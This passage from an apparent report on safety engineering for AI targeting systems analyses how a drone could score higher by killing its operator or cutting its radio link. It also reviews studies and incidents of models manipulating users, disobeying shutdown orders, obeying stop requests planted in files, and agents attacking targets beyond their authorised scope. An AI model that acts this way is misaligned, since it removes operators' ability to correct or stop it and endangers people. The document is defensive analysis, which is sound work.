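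Contract terms can require a supplier to give notice of updates, disclose known changes in what the model refuses, and support the old version for a fixed period. In June 2026, the White House called for terms against unapproved shutdowns. These would be most useful for hosted services, where the supplier can switch off the model. But a contract only lets the buyer penalize a supplier after a breach, which is too late for a unit that needs working software while under attack.

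Permission for "all lawful uses" would not remove refusals trained into the model either. The government acknowledged the limits of such permission in the California case, where it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the department's contractual rights. Even a supplier acting in good faith may not know everything that retraining has changed. Contracts should therefore give the customer the right to test each version and reject it, so that safety doesn't depend on the supplier's assurances.

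## Could the system learn to work against its operators?

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator. In his account, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and the operator had the final say over each attack. The drone earned points for every site it destroyed, so when the operator vetoed an attack, it killed the operator. Engineers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

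The simulation never took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, said on 2 June that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), could not verify every simulation that the Air Force and its partners may have run, but found no evidence of this one. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false.

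Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible" and said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that. His reasoning holds under certain conditions, but the story leaves some of them unclear. If the drone could not fire without a person's permission, killing that person would have left it unable to attack. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own rules, and why its designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

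### A drone with ten targets

A hypothetical example shows when a system would score higher by removing its operator's veto. A drone has ten targets worth one point each and attacks every target the operator does not veto. The operator vetoes three.

| What the drone does | Points for targets | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Kills the operator, with no penalty for doing so | 10 | 0 | 10 |
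| Kills the operator, with a penalty of 100 | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Cuts the radio link | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If training leads the drone to do whatever earns the most points, a penalty of more than three points for killing the operator makes obeying the better option. Cutting the radio link would still carry no penalty. The designers could penalise that too, but the drone might then fly out of radio range. They would have to think of every way the drone could escape the operator's control, because any one they missed could still earn more points than obeying.

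The gain from removing the veto equals the number of vetoed targets minus the penalty. The drone therefore has a stronger incentive to remove the veto when an operator vetoes five targets than when an operator vetoes one, which puts the most careful operators in the most danger. The risk of failure weakens this incentive. If the operators responded to a failed attempt by switching the drone off before it attacked anything, an attempt would need more than a 70 per cent chance of success to score higher on average than the seven points for obeying.

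Changing how the drone earns points works better than adding penalties. If it earns a point only for a target that the operator has approved, cutting the link earns nothing. But the drone could still raise its score from seven to ten by getting the operator to approve the other three targets. The designers could also give it one point for each veto, so that obeying the operator and removing the operator would both earn ten. Even a small change could break this tie. If using fuel also lowered the score, the drone would do best by nominating targets that the operator was sure to veto.

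Hamilton's outcome can therefore occur only if the objective leaves out the operator's authority and the software plans over several steps. The software must also have some model of how the veto affects its score, and an available action that removes the veto.

Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, calls the story an alignment problem, meaning that a system does what its designers asked for in a way that conflicts with what they want. He argues that a drone that fired on its operator in testing would fail the review that Directive 3000.09 requires, and that tests exist to find such behaviour. His argument holds if the test includes the conditions that would lead to the behaviour. Testers using a simulator with no radio tower, for example, could not discover that the drone would attack one.

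Wood also describes benchmarks that two US Army War College researchers proposed for autonomous weapons. Under these, a robot should find new ways of fighting and sometimes depart from its orders to serve a larger aim. Designers who reward this kind of initiative also give the system more chances to find a way around a veto.

### Why a one-step ranker has no such plan

An ordinary target recommender lacks most of the four ingredients. It calculates each object's score from an image, a label and a priority, then moves to the next object. During training, engineers adjust the image model so that its labels match people's labels. If it labels an allied radio tower as an enemy launcher, its accuracy falls, and no later gain can offset that because the calculation doesn't count later results. A veto on one object has no effect on the score of the next.

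Poor proxies and feedback loops can make the ranker dangerous to friendly troops, but they don't amount to a strategy against the operator. The ranker has no representation of the operator's veto, and it can only output a number.

### Learning what the reviewer will approve

A recommender that earns points for approvals is an intermediate case. It can influence what the reviewer approves by selecting what the reviewer sees, but it can't silence the reviewer.

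*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies this problem in social media. User tampering occurs when a recommender changes a user's opinions because the change makes its later recommendations more successful. The test compares the real recommender with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect people's opinions. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one exploits tampering.

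They trained a recommender on five simulated users. Each session had 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers programmed the users so that posts from the opposing side strengthened their existing views. The chance of a click could not rise above 75 per cent.

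For left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked, then the second quarter showing mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the user, who was by then further to the left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not learn to polarise the centrist user, because its posts could not change that user's views.

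Planning matters because the extra clicks come later. Suppose a recommender shows 30 posts, and ten opposing posts are enough to raise the chance of a click from 40 to 75 per cent. Those ten bring in about one click and the remaining 20 bring in 15, for a total of about 16. Showing left-wing posts from the start would bring in 12. A recommender that chooses posts only for the next click would never show the first opposing post, because that post has a 10 per cent chance of a click instead of 40.

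This is evidence that training can find such a strategy where one exists, but the researchers wrote the users' reactions themselves, so it does not show that people respond this way. Training kept returning to the polarising strategy even though its advantage was small. A much simpler recommender, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks.

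Recommenders that don't plan can shift people's preferences too. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that a one-step recommender moved simulated users' preferences in the same direction as one that planned ahead, though less far. On their measure, which penalises unwanted shifts, the planning recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the one-step version, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained to avoid such shifts. Their baseline for a "natural" shift was how preferences would change if users saw random items.

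Even a targeting system that acts in a single step could learn to work against its operators if it also selected the evidence they see. Suppose it chooses three images of a building to show an analyst, and images that include a football field usually lead to a refusal. Training on approvals would teach it to choose images without the field. The analyst would then approve more targets, which would look like an improvement.

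Language models can learn subtler versions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of analysts were vulnerable, a random check of 20 analysts would have only a one in three chance of including any of them.

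No public account describes a targeting system that its developers trained to maximise approvals. Analysts do correct Maven's labels, but those corrections record what an object is, not whether someone agreed to attack it. The language models inside such systems are a partial exception, because developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings concern general conversation rather than strikes, so the pressure to please an analyst would be indirect. It would become direct if a supplier started rewarding the model for analysts' approvals, which would be an easy mistake because approvals are plentiful and take little effort to collect.

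### Can designers make a system accept interruption?

Researchers have proved that some learning systems won't learn to resist being interrupted, but only under assumptions that a weapon may not meet. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) opens with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

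Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does can depend on a detail of the learning method. Two common methods estimate the value of an action as follows:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. When a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, so the action that led there looks worse. Q-learning leaves out the forced stop and uses the best available action instead, which makes it safely interruptible. Engineers can make Sarsa safely interruptible too by having it calculate with the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

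If the drone with ten targets used Q-learning, it would value a vetoed target as if the attack were going ahead. Obeying vetoes and cutting the link would both appear to be worth ten points, so the drone would have no reason to attack the radio tower. This works only if designers build the veto as a forced change in the drone's behaviour. If the veto is an event in the drone's surroundings, such as a locked weapon, the drone can learn that vetoes reduce its score.

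The proof assumes a correct reward, which Hamilton's drone did not have. It also assumes that the system can reach every situation and keeps trying every action, which nobody would allow with live weapons. The system must also sometimes ignore the stop button early in training, or it may never learn what would have happened without the interruption. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it could ignore up to 14 per cent of button presses after 1,000 steps and up to 7 per cent after a million. Engineers could avoid that danger by training the system in a simulator and stopping its learning before use. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include techniques developers now commonly use to train language models.

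*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a different approach, in which the system accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The robot tries to produce the most value for the person, but it does not know how valuable the action would be.

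Suppose a correct strike is worth 10 and a mistaken one −30. The table gives the average value of each choice for robots with different degrees of certainty.

| Robot's estimate that the strike is correct | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is 80 per cent sure that a strike is right, it does much better by waiting, because the person will usually stop a bad strike. Once it is more than about 96 per cent sure, it does better by bypassing a person who errs 10 per cent of the time. The safety of this design therefore depends on the robot judging its own uncertainty accurately, and the overconfident Air Force targeting model shows how badly wrong such judgements can be.

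The design also assumes that the robot already tries to serve the person's interests, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem, and that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the second assumption and found that the best strategy sometimes includes avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication between the two could even make the robot defer less. Targeting software often has more data than the person supervising it, so this version of the game is more realistic.

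*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more broadly that no single reward function can make a system meet five requirements for accepting correction throughout a class of environments in which it can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. Designers therefore cannot expect to find one reward function that is safe everywhere. The result does not mean that every such system will resist correction, and a narrow one in a well-understood setting might still behave well.

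Obeying every request to stop may not be desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to obey to specified circumstances, because the right behaviour depends on the situation. An air defence battery that shut down on a forged order during a missile attack would fail its operators as badly as one that ignored a real order.

### What current models do when told to stop

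The drone and the robot are imaginary, but researchers have tested how real AI agents respond to a stop order. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues took records of agents doing software work, inserted a shutdown request at a chosen point and gave the edited records to seven current models. In each of the 63,000 tests, the model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

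| Source of the tasks | Requests not obeyed | Highest rate for one model | Not obeyed after a confirmed signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 0.4% |
| SWE-chat, recorded sessions with real developers | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 0.9% |

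The last column is the overall rate multiplied by the share of disobedient responses that followed a successful check. Across all three sources, models disobeyed an order they had confirmed as genuine about once in 200 tests.

In many of the responses, the models said they wanted to finish the work. When a request said the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 answered, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the command-line tests, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the responses that gave this reason used the available check. In the software-repair tests, about half of the disobedient responses gave no reason. A separate AI model sorted the reasons, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish what caused the behaviour.

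An earlier set of 4,200 tests used plain-text requests with no signature or named operator. The models disobeyed 12 per cent of these requests, and in 77 per cent of those cases they carried on without registering a refusal or a delay. On command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 disobeyed 23 per cent of the time without the signature system and never with it.

The researchers also hid false stop requests in files that the models read during their work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. The models that most readily obeyed genuine requests were generally also the easiest to stop with false ones. An enemy could exploit this in a military system by using a false stop order to switch off a useful tool in the middle of an attack.

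These experiments are weak evidence for anything like Hamilton's drone. No model had a chance to disable an off switch, and in the two benchmark settings the researchers did not carry out the commands the models proposed. The researchers also defined disobedience broadly. In 18.5 per cent of the disobedient responses in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected "postpone", which looks more like confusion than resistance. Disobedience fell sharply after the researchers added signatures, reminders and a named operator, which suggests that much of the apparent resistance was doubt about who was asking.

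A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Separate AI judges found the tests based on real developers' sessions harder to recognise as tests, and the disobedience rate in those tests was between the rates on the two benchmarks. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't clearly show that awareness of being tested raised or lowered the rate.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

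Two cases from 2026 more closely resemble the drone's pursuit of points. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

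The incident partly answers the objection that dangerous behaviour appears only in artificial set-ups, because the victim was real. It also shows how a veto can fail without anyone removing it, since people cannot veto an action they do not know about. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). However, the agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise, so the case is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office tasks. They also did not attack the people who ran them.

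In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model completed an unrequested cyber attack on targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off, so the 29.2 per cent figure reflects the model's tendencies rather than the risk from the public product.

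GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the most obedient models in Biyani and colleagues' tests, disobeying no more than 0.3 per cent of signed stop requests in any setting. A model can therefore stop reliably when told to and still exceed its instructions before then. A force that tested only whether a model obeys stop orders would not detect that it exceeds its instructions.

### From software tasks to target lists

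A language-model agent inside targeting software could have more of the four ingredients than an image ranker. It can plan over many steps and use its instructions to identify who may stop it. Its task and training determine whether it has a harmful objective, and its permissions determine whether it can weaken the veto. No public account of Maven describes a language model that can fire a weapon or change who has authority to approve an attack.

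The most plausible failure is therefore much less dramatic than the drone story. Suppose allied troops enter an area and an officer orders an agent to stop nominating targets there. If the agent delays obeying for ten minutes to complete its list, it would add two or three nominations in a campaign that strikes 340 targets a day. A reviewer might reject them, or might assume that the agent had already taken the order into account. Similarly, an agent told to find 100 targets might use unauthorised data or tools if it could not otherwise reach that number.

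The rates measured in these experiments can't be applied to targeting systems. The experiments involved software tasks, and a model might be more cautious about killing people than about finishing a repair. It might also be less cautious if the request looked like a game, as OpenAI's models were in Vals AI's trials. Military versions such as Claude Gov also differ from the commercial models that researchers usually test. Estimating the rate for a targeting system would require testing the actual model with its real permissions and realistic stop orders, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

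In all of Biyani and colleagues' tests, the model itself decided whether to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for undoing the agent's effects. In targeting, undoing an agent's effects matters as much as shutting it down, because stopping the agent does not withdraw a nomination it has already sent to an artillery unit.

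## How do engineers limit the harm from a component they cannot trust?

Engineers surround a component they cannot trust with simpler parts they can check, which stop its mistakes before anyone gets hurt. On a railway, a signaller can request a green light at any time, but a separate mechanism called an interlocking keeps the signal red until the track ahead is clear. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure drops the rods and stops the reaction. A military force could protect its troops from a target recommender in similar ways, but the protection would be weaker because someone has to identify who is friendly, and holding fire can also be deadly.

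### Grading the danger

The US military's main safety standard is MIL-STD-882. Under its 2012 version, the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, engineers grade the severity of each possible accident and then its probability. An accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million is catastrophic, so any attack on friendly troops qualifies. Probability ranges from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two grades into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

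The one-in-a-million limit has no deep justification. According to a briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee took it from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable. In the same briefing, "remote", the next more likely grade, covers probabilities between one in a million and one in a thousand.

The assessed risk depends heavily on what engineers count. Patriot had two fratricides in 11 engagements in 2003, and that rate makes the risk high. Per coalition flight, the rate is one in 20,500, which counts as remote and makes the risk serious. If the batteries made four million observations of friendly aircraft, the rate per observation is one in two million, which counts as improbable and makes the risk only medium. The standard requires engineers to record their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which unit they chose.

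The standard treats the probability of a software failure as too hard to estimate, because each program is different and has no useful failure history. Engineers instead rate software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The table shows the checks they must carry out when an accident could kill someone.

| Role of the software | Possible example in targeting | Required checks |
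|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in safely | Automatic fire at a missile seconds away | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | A battery that fires unless its crew stops it | The same |
| Redundant: a person completes the command, and several independent safeguards exist | A recommender whose targets two separate sources confirm | The same, without the analysis of code |
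| Influential: the software informs a decision | A recommender that planners use as one source among many | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |

A supplier can therefore reduce the required work by arguing that a person makes the decision. But the third row applies only if the safeguards are independent, and the reviews of the school in Minab apparently were not independent. If reviewers see only the software's data, engineers should grade the recommender as if it had much more control.

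The standard also ranks remedies. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design that reduces it, a device that interrupts the accident, a warning, and finally procedures and training. For accidents that could kill, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A lock that prevents a launch towards friendly troops is therefore a stronger remedy than an order telling analysts to check every target carefully.

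### Working backwards from a shootdown

The matrix grades only hazards that someone has already identified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others, including those that arise when every part works as designed. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how a US Army safety office uses STPA.

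Engineers begin by naming a loss, such as a Patriot battery hitting a friendly aircraft. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Headquarters directs the crew, the crew directs the computer and launchers, and the radar and IFF report on the aircraft. For each order, the engineers consider four ways it could cause the loss. They then look for causes and write a constraint to prevent each one.

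| How an order can be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The crew fires at a friendly jet | The jet's transponder has failed, and the computer has labelled the jet a missile | A missing IFF reply must never be enough to make a track hostile |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The crew does not abort an interceptor that is following a friendly jet | Headquarters recognises the jet but cannot reach the crew | The crew must be able to abort and must receive identity reports until impact |
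| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An officer readies the launchers before cancelling an automatic engagement | The screen does not show that an engagement is pending | Readying a launcher must never fire it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An order to hold fire ends before the last jet has landed | The battery has an outdated flight plan | The order must stay in force until controllers have accounted for every jet |

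The third accident can happen without anything breaking. It resembles the loss of the F/A-18 in April 2003, when the launchers and the computer both worked as designed.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applied the same theory to the Tornado and found weaknesses outside the battery. The speed and height rules for landing at the jet's base took no account of nearby Patriot batteries. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault, and nobody reported the Tornado's IFF silence during its mission. McCarthy recommended corridors for returning aircraft, an IFF check whenever a new controller takes over, and a second way to identify aircraft. He noted that commanders could not keep friendly aircraft out of range, because the mission required both aircraft and missile defences.

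McCarthy already knew how the accident ended, which makes missing constraints easier to find. The Army office has also used STPA in advance, on drones for a planned helicopter fleet. Mutuel reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases, but that its success depends on choosing the right team. The briefing calls such methods "an avenue but not a complete solution".

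### How a run-time monitor works

A machine can enforce some of these constraints. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately verified component that overrides a complex one when the system is about to cross a safety limit. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why learned software needs one. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot do this with a learned model's code, and an unfamiliar input may trigger behaviour that no test revealed.

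Many times a second, the monitor predicts the state x that would follow from the complex controller's command. It then applies one rule:

if x is in S, carry out the command; otherwise, switch to the backup

The safe set S contains every state from which the simple backup can still prevent an accident. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the complex controller.

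The best-known military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, where the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The monitor predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override the backup.

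Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and a constant 200 metres per second, losing 141 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second, the jet loses 141 metres during the roll and about 290 more in the pull-up. With a margin of 50 metres, the backup must take over at about 480 metres, or 3.4 seconds before the jet would hit the ground. At 400 metres the jet is undamaged but outside the safe set, because the backup can no longer save it.

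If the system took over much earlier, it would be safer in this dive but would interfere when pilots flew low on purpose. So Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary. A targeting monitor would face the same problem, because crews would look for ways around it if it often blocked valid shots.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly because it is older. No newer total appears to be public, although the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports continuing work to expand and upgrade the system. One of the saved pilots was a student who had lost consciousness.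 Such cases are strong evidence that the system saves pilots, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up without help.

The FAA VAIL Project, which documents the system's design, says the system has cut F-16 deaths from flying into terrain to zero since its installation. This can only refer to jets that had the system, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, after the Air Force had begun fitting it. The laboratory, a developer of the system, estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. Tucker Hamilton, who directed an F-35 test force and later told the story of the drone that killed its operator, called the system "proven in the F-16".

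### From terrain to friendly troops

A targeting monitor would check each proposed attack against conditions that engineers can write down. The recommender could propose anything, but the weapon would fire only if every condition held.

The closest equivalent to the terrain map is a list of no-fire zones. Zones around hospitals can be fixed, but a zone around friendly troops has to grow as their last position report gets older. If the report could be wrong by 50 metres and the weapon is dangerous within 150 metres, the radius is

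50 m + 150 m + top speed × age of the report

| Age of the report | Patrol on foot (5 km/h) | Vehicle (40 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.4 km | 1.5 km |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 km | 6.9 km |
| 1 hour | 5.2 km | 40 km |

When reports of friendly troops' positions are recent, the monitor blocks only shots close to them. After an hour without news of one vehicle, it blocks every shot within 40 kilometres of the vehicle's last reported position, and commanders would probably tell their staff to ignore the monitor. The protection therefore depends on frequent reports as much as on the monitor. Corridors for returning aircraft need fewer reports because controllers set them beforehand. But a damaged jet may have to leave its corridor, and an enemy who discovers the route may send a missile along it.

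Target records could also have expiry dates, after which the weapon stays locked until someone checks the target again. If 1 per cent of military sites change use each year, as in the earlier example, a two-year limit keeps the outdated share of any group of entries below 2 per cent. The Minab entry would probably have expired years before the strike. A vehicle's record might need to expire within minutes. Expiry dates help only if renewal requires a recent image, because staff with 1,000 expired records might otherwise renew them all without checking the targets.

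To check a target's identity, the monitor could require evidence from two sources that fail for different reasons. For example, a missing IFF reply might count against an aircraft only if the aircraft was also outside every friendly corridor.

A weapon interlock enforces these conditions by cutting off the firing signal until they are all met. The recommender must have no access to the interlock, because an agent that could edit the no-fire list, for example, could delete the entry that blocked its own nomination. As with the Patriot launchers, releasing the interlock must never be enough to fire the weapon.

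The weapon should stay locked if a report is missing, a record has expired or the monitor crashes. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, calls this kind of strategy "safe fail" and suggests that software could also detect when its output is uncertain and hand control back to people. This is hard to do reliably. In simulations Johnson cites, machine-learning models predicted whether a ship would defeat a swarm of drones with a laser. They were wrong in 29 of 207 predictions, including nine in which they predicted a win but the ship lost. A safe-fail design would have to identify those nine before the battle, early enough for the crew to take over.

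### When holding fire is dangerous

Engineers can map terrain years before a flight because it stays in place and nobody disguises it. No map shows whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, so the monitor has to sense this, often with the same equipment that gave the recommender wrong data. On USS Gettysburg, for example, a monitor that relied on the faulty IFF would have had the same wrong information as the crew.

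An F-16 also has a manoeuvre that is almost always safer than continuing towards the ground, but a battery under missile attack has no such option. If engineers repeat the STPA with a missile hitting the base as the loss to prevent, holding fire becomes an unsafe action, and some of the new constraints conflict with the old ones.

Suppose a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, and mistakenly shooting down a jet kills two, as with the Tornado. If interceptors never miss, holding fire saves lives on average only when the chance that the track is a missile is below 2 ÷ (28 + 2), or about 7 per cent. If they stop only half of the missiles but always hit a jet, the limit rises to 12.5 per cent. A battery that held fire whenever it was unsure would therefore lose more lives than it saved. When the target is a parked launcher that is not about to fire, waiting usually does much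 less harm, so keeping the weapon locked is a better default.

Engineers can make missile defence safer by limiting automatic fire to tracks too fast to be aircraft. A Scud travels at about 2,000 metres per second, while fighters rarely exceed 700, so the minimum speed for automatic fire could be 1,000. Like a terrain map, this limit relies on information available before the battle, in this case the top speed of friendly jets. For slower tracks, the monitor could require a second source before any launch. This might have stopped the shot at the Tornado, but it would also delay fire at real anti-radiation missiles, some of which fly at speeds closer to a jet's.

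A speed limit might not have saved the F/A-18. If Hawley was right that the missile on the screen was a false track, that track could have passed the speed test. The monitor would also have needed to check for friendly aircraft near the interceptor's path, which again requires someone to know where those aircraft are.

### Several monitors and shared failures

A monitor can fail too, so engineers often install more than one. Suppose each monitor wrongly allows 1 per cent of dangerous shots and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of valid ones. Their combined error rates depend on how many monitors must object before the weapon locks, and on whether they fail for the same reasons.

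| Rule for blocking a shot | Dangerous shots allowed, independent failures | Dangerous shots allowed, one failure in ten shared | Valid shots blocked, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can block | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2% |
| Two of three must object | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Nuclear plants often use two-out-of-three voting because it reduces both dangerous failures and needless shutdowns. It would suit missile defence for the same reason, since people can die when a shot is wrongly blocked as well as when one is wrongly fired.

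The third column shows the effect of common-cause failures, which disable every monitor at once. Each monitor fails on 1 per cent of dangerous shots, and a tenth of those failures are shared, so all the monitors fail together on at least 0.1 per cent of dangerous shots, however many identical copies are added. With two monitors, reducing the shared portion from 10 to 2 per cent of failures lowers the rate from 0.11 to 0.03 per cent.

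Engineers reduce shared failures by using different sensors, power supplies and programming teams. In a targeting system, the monitor and the recommender also need separate data.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers divide that broad claim into smaller ones that they can support separately.

For a recommender connected to artillery, the main claim might be that the system will not direct fire at friendly troops who have reported their position in the last ten minutes. One supporting claim is that the monitor blocks every shot into a no-fire zone, which engineers could support with a mathematical check of the zones and tests on the actual launcher. A second is that position reports arrive correctly and on time, which they could support with records from exercises. A third is that the weapon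 locks when reports stop, which they could test by unplugging the data link.

An independent reviewer then looks for facts that would defeat each claim. The claim about position reports is probably the weakest, because an exercise may not include enemy jamming or forged reports. A commander who knows this can watch for both. Once jamming starts, the safety case no longer supports using the system in the same way.

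A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious design flaws.

### What the standards cover

Civil standards for machine learning are newer and less complete than those for ordinary software. In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lets engineers use a run-time monitor instead of proving that a complex function is safe by design. ASTM gives ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot as examples. The standard covers the protection around a learned model but not how to train or test the model. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on that problem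 in 2019, and the European Union's aviation safety agency published detailed proposals for consultation in November 2025.

Car makers have more safety standards to draw on. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera model works as designed but mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. These documents are useful for military vehicles, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) recommends ISO 26262 because MIL-STD-882E, the military standard, gives little detail on specific remedies. They are less useful for targeting, because a car that cannot identify an object can usually slow down or stop.

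The U.S. military's system safety standard is further behind. A speaker at a National Defense Industrial Association conference said in 2023 that it contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. By October 2024, a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in it and was still considering whether to revise, replace or cancel it (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The 2023 version (Department of Defense, 2023, *Standard Practice System Safety*) was still listed as current in June 2026, and instructions the U.S. Air Force issued that May rely on it (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Engineers can therefore follow the standard in full and still get no specific advice on mislabelled training data or on what to do when the battlefield no longer resembles that data.

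## Can testing and review show that the system is safe enough?

Testing can show that an AI targeting system does not often make a particular mistake. To show that it will almost never nominate friendly troops as targets, engineers would need hundreds of thousands of realistic trials, and they might have to repeat many of them after each update. Official reviews do not make up for this limit on testing, because the Pentagon's strictest review is for autonomous weapons and excludes most software that only recommends targets.

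### How many clean trials are enough?

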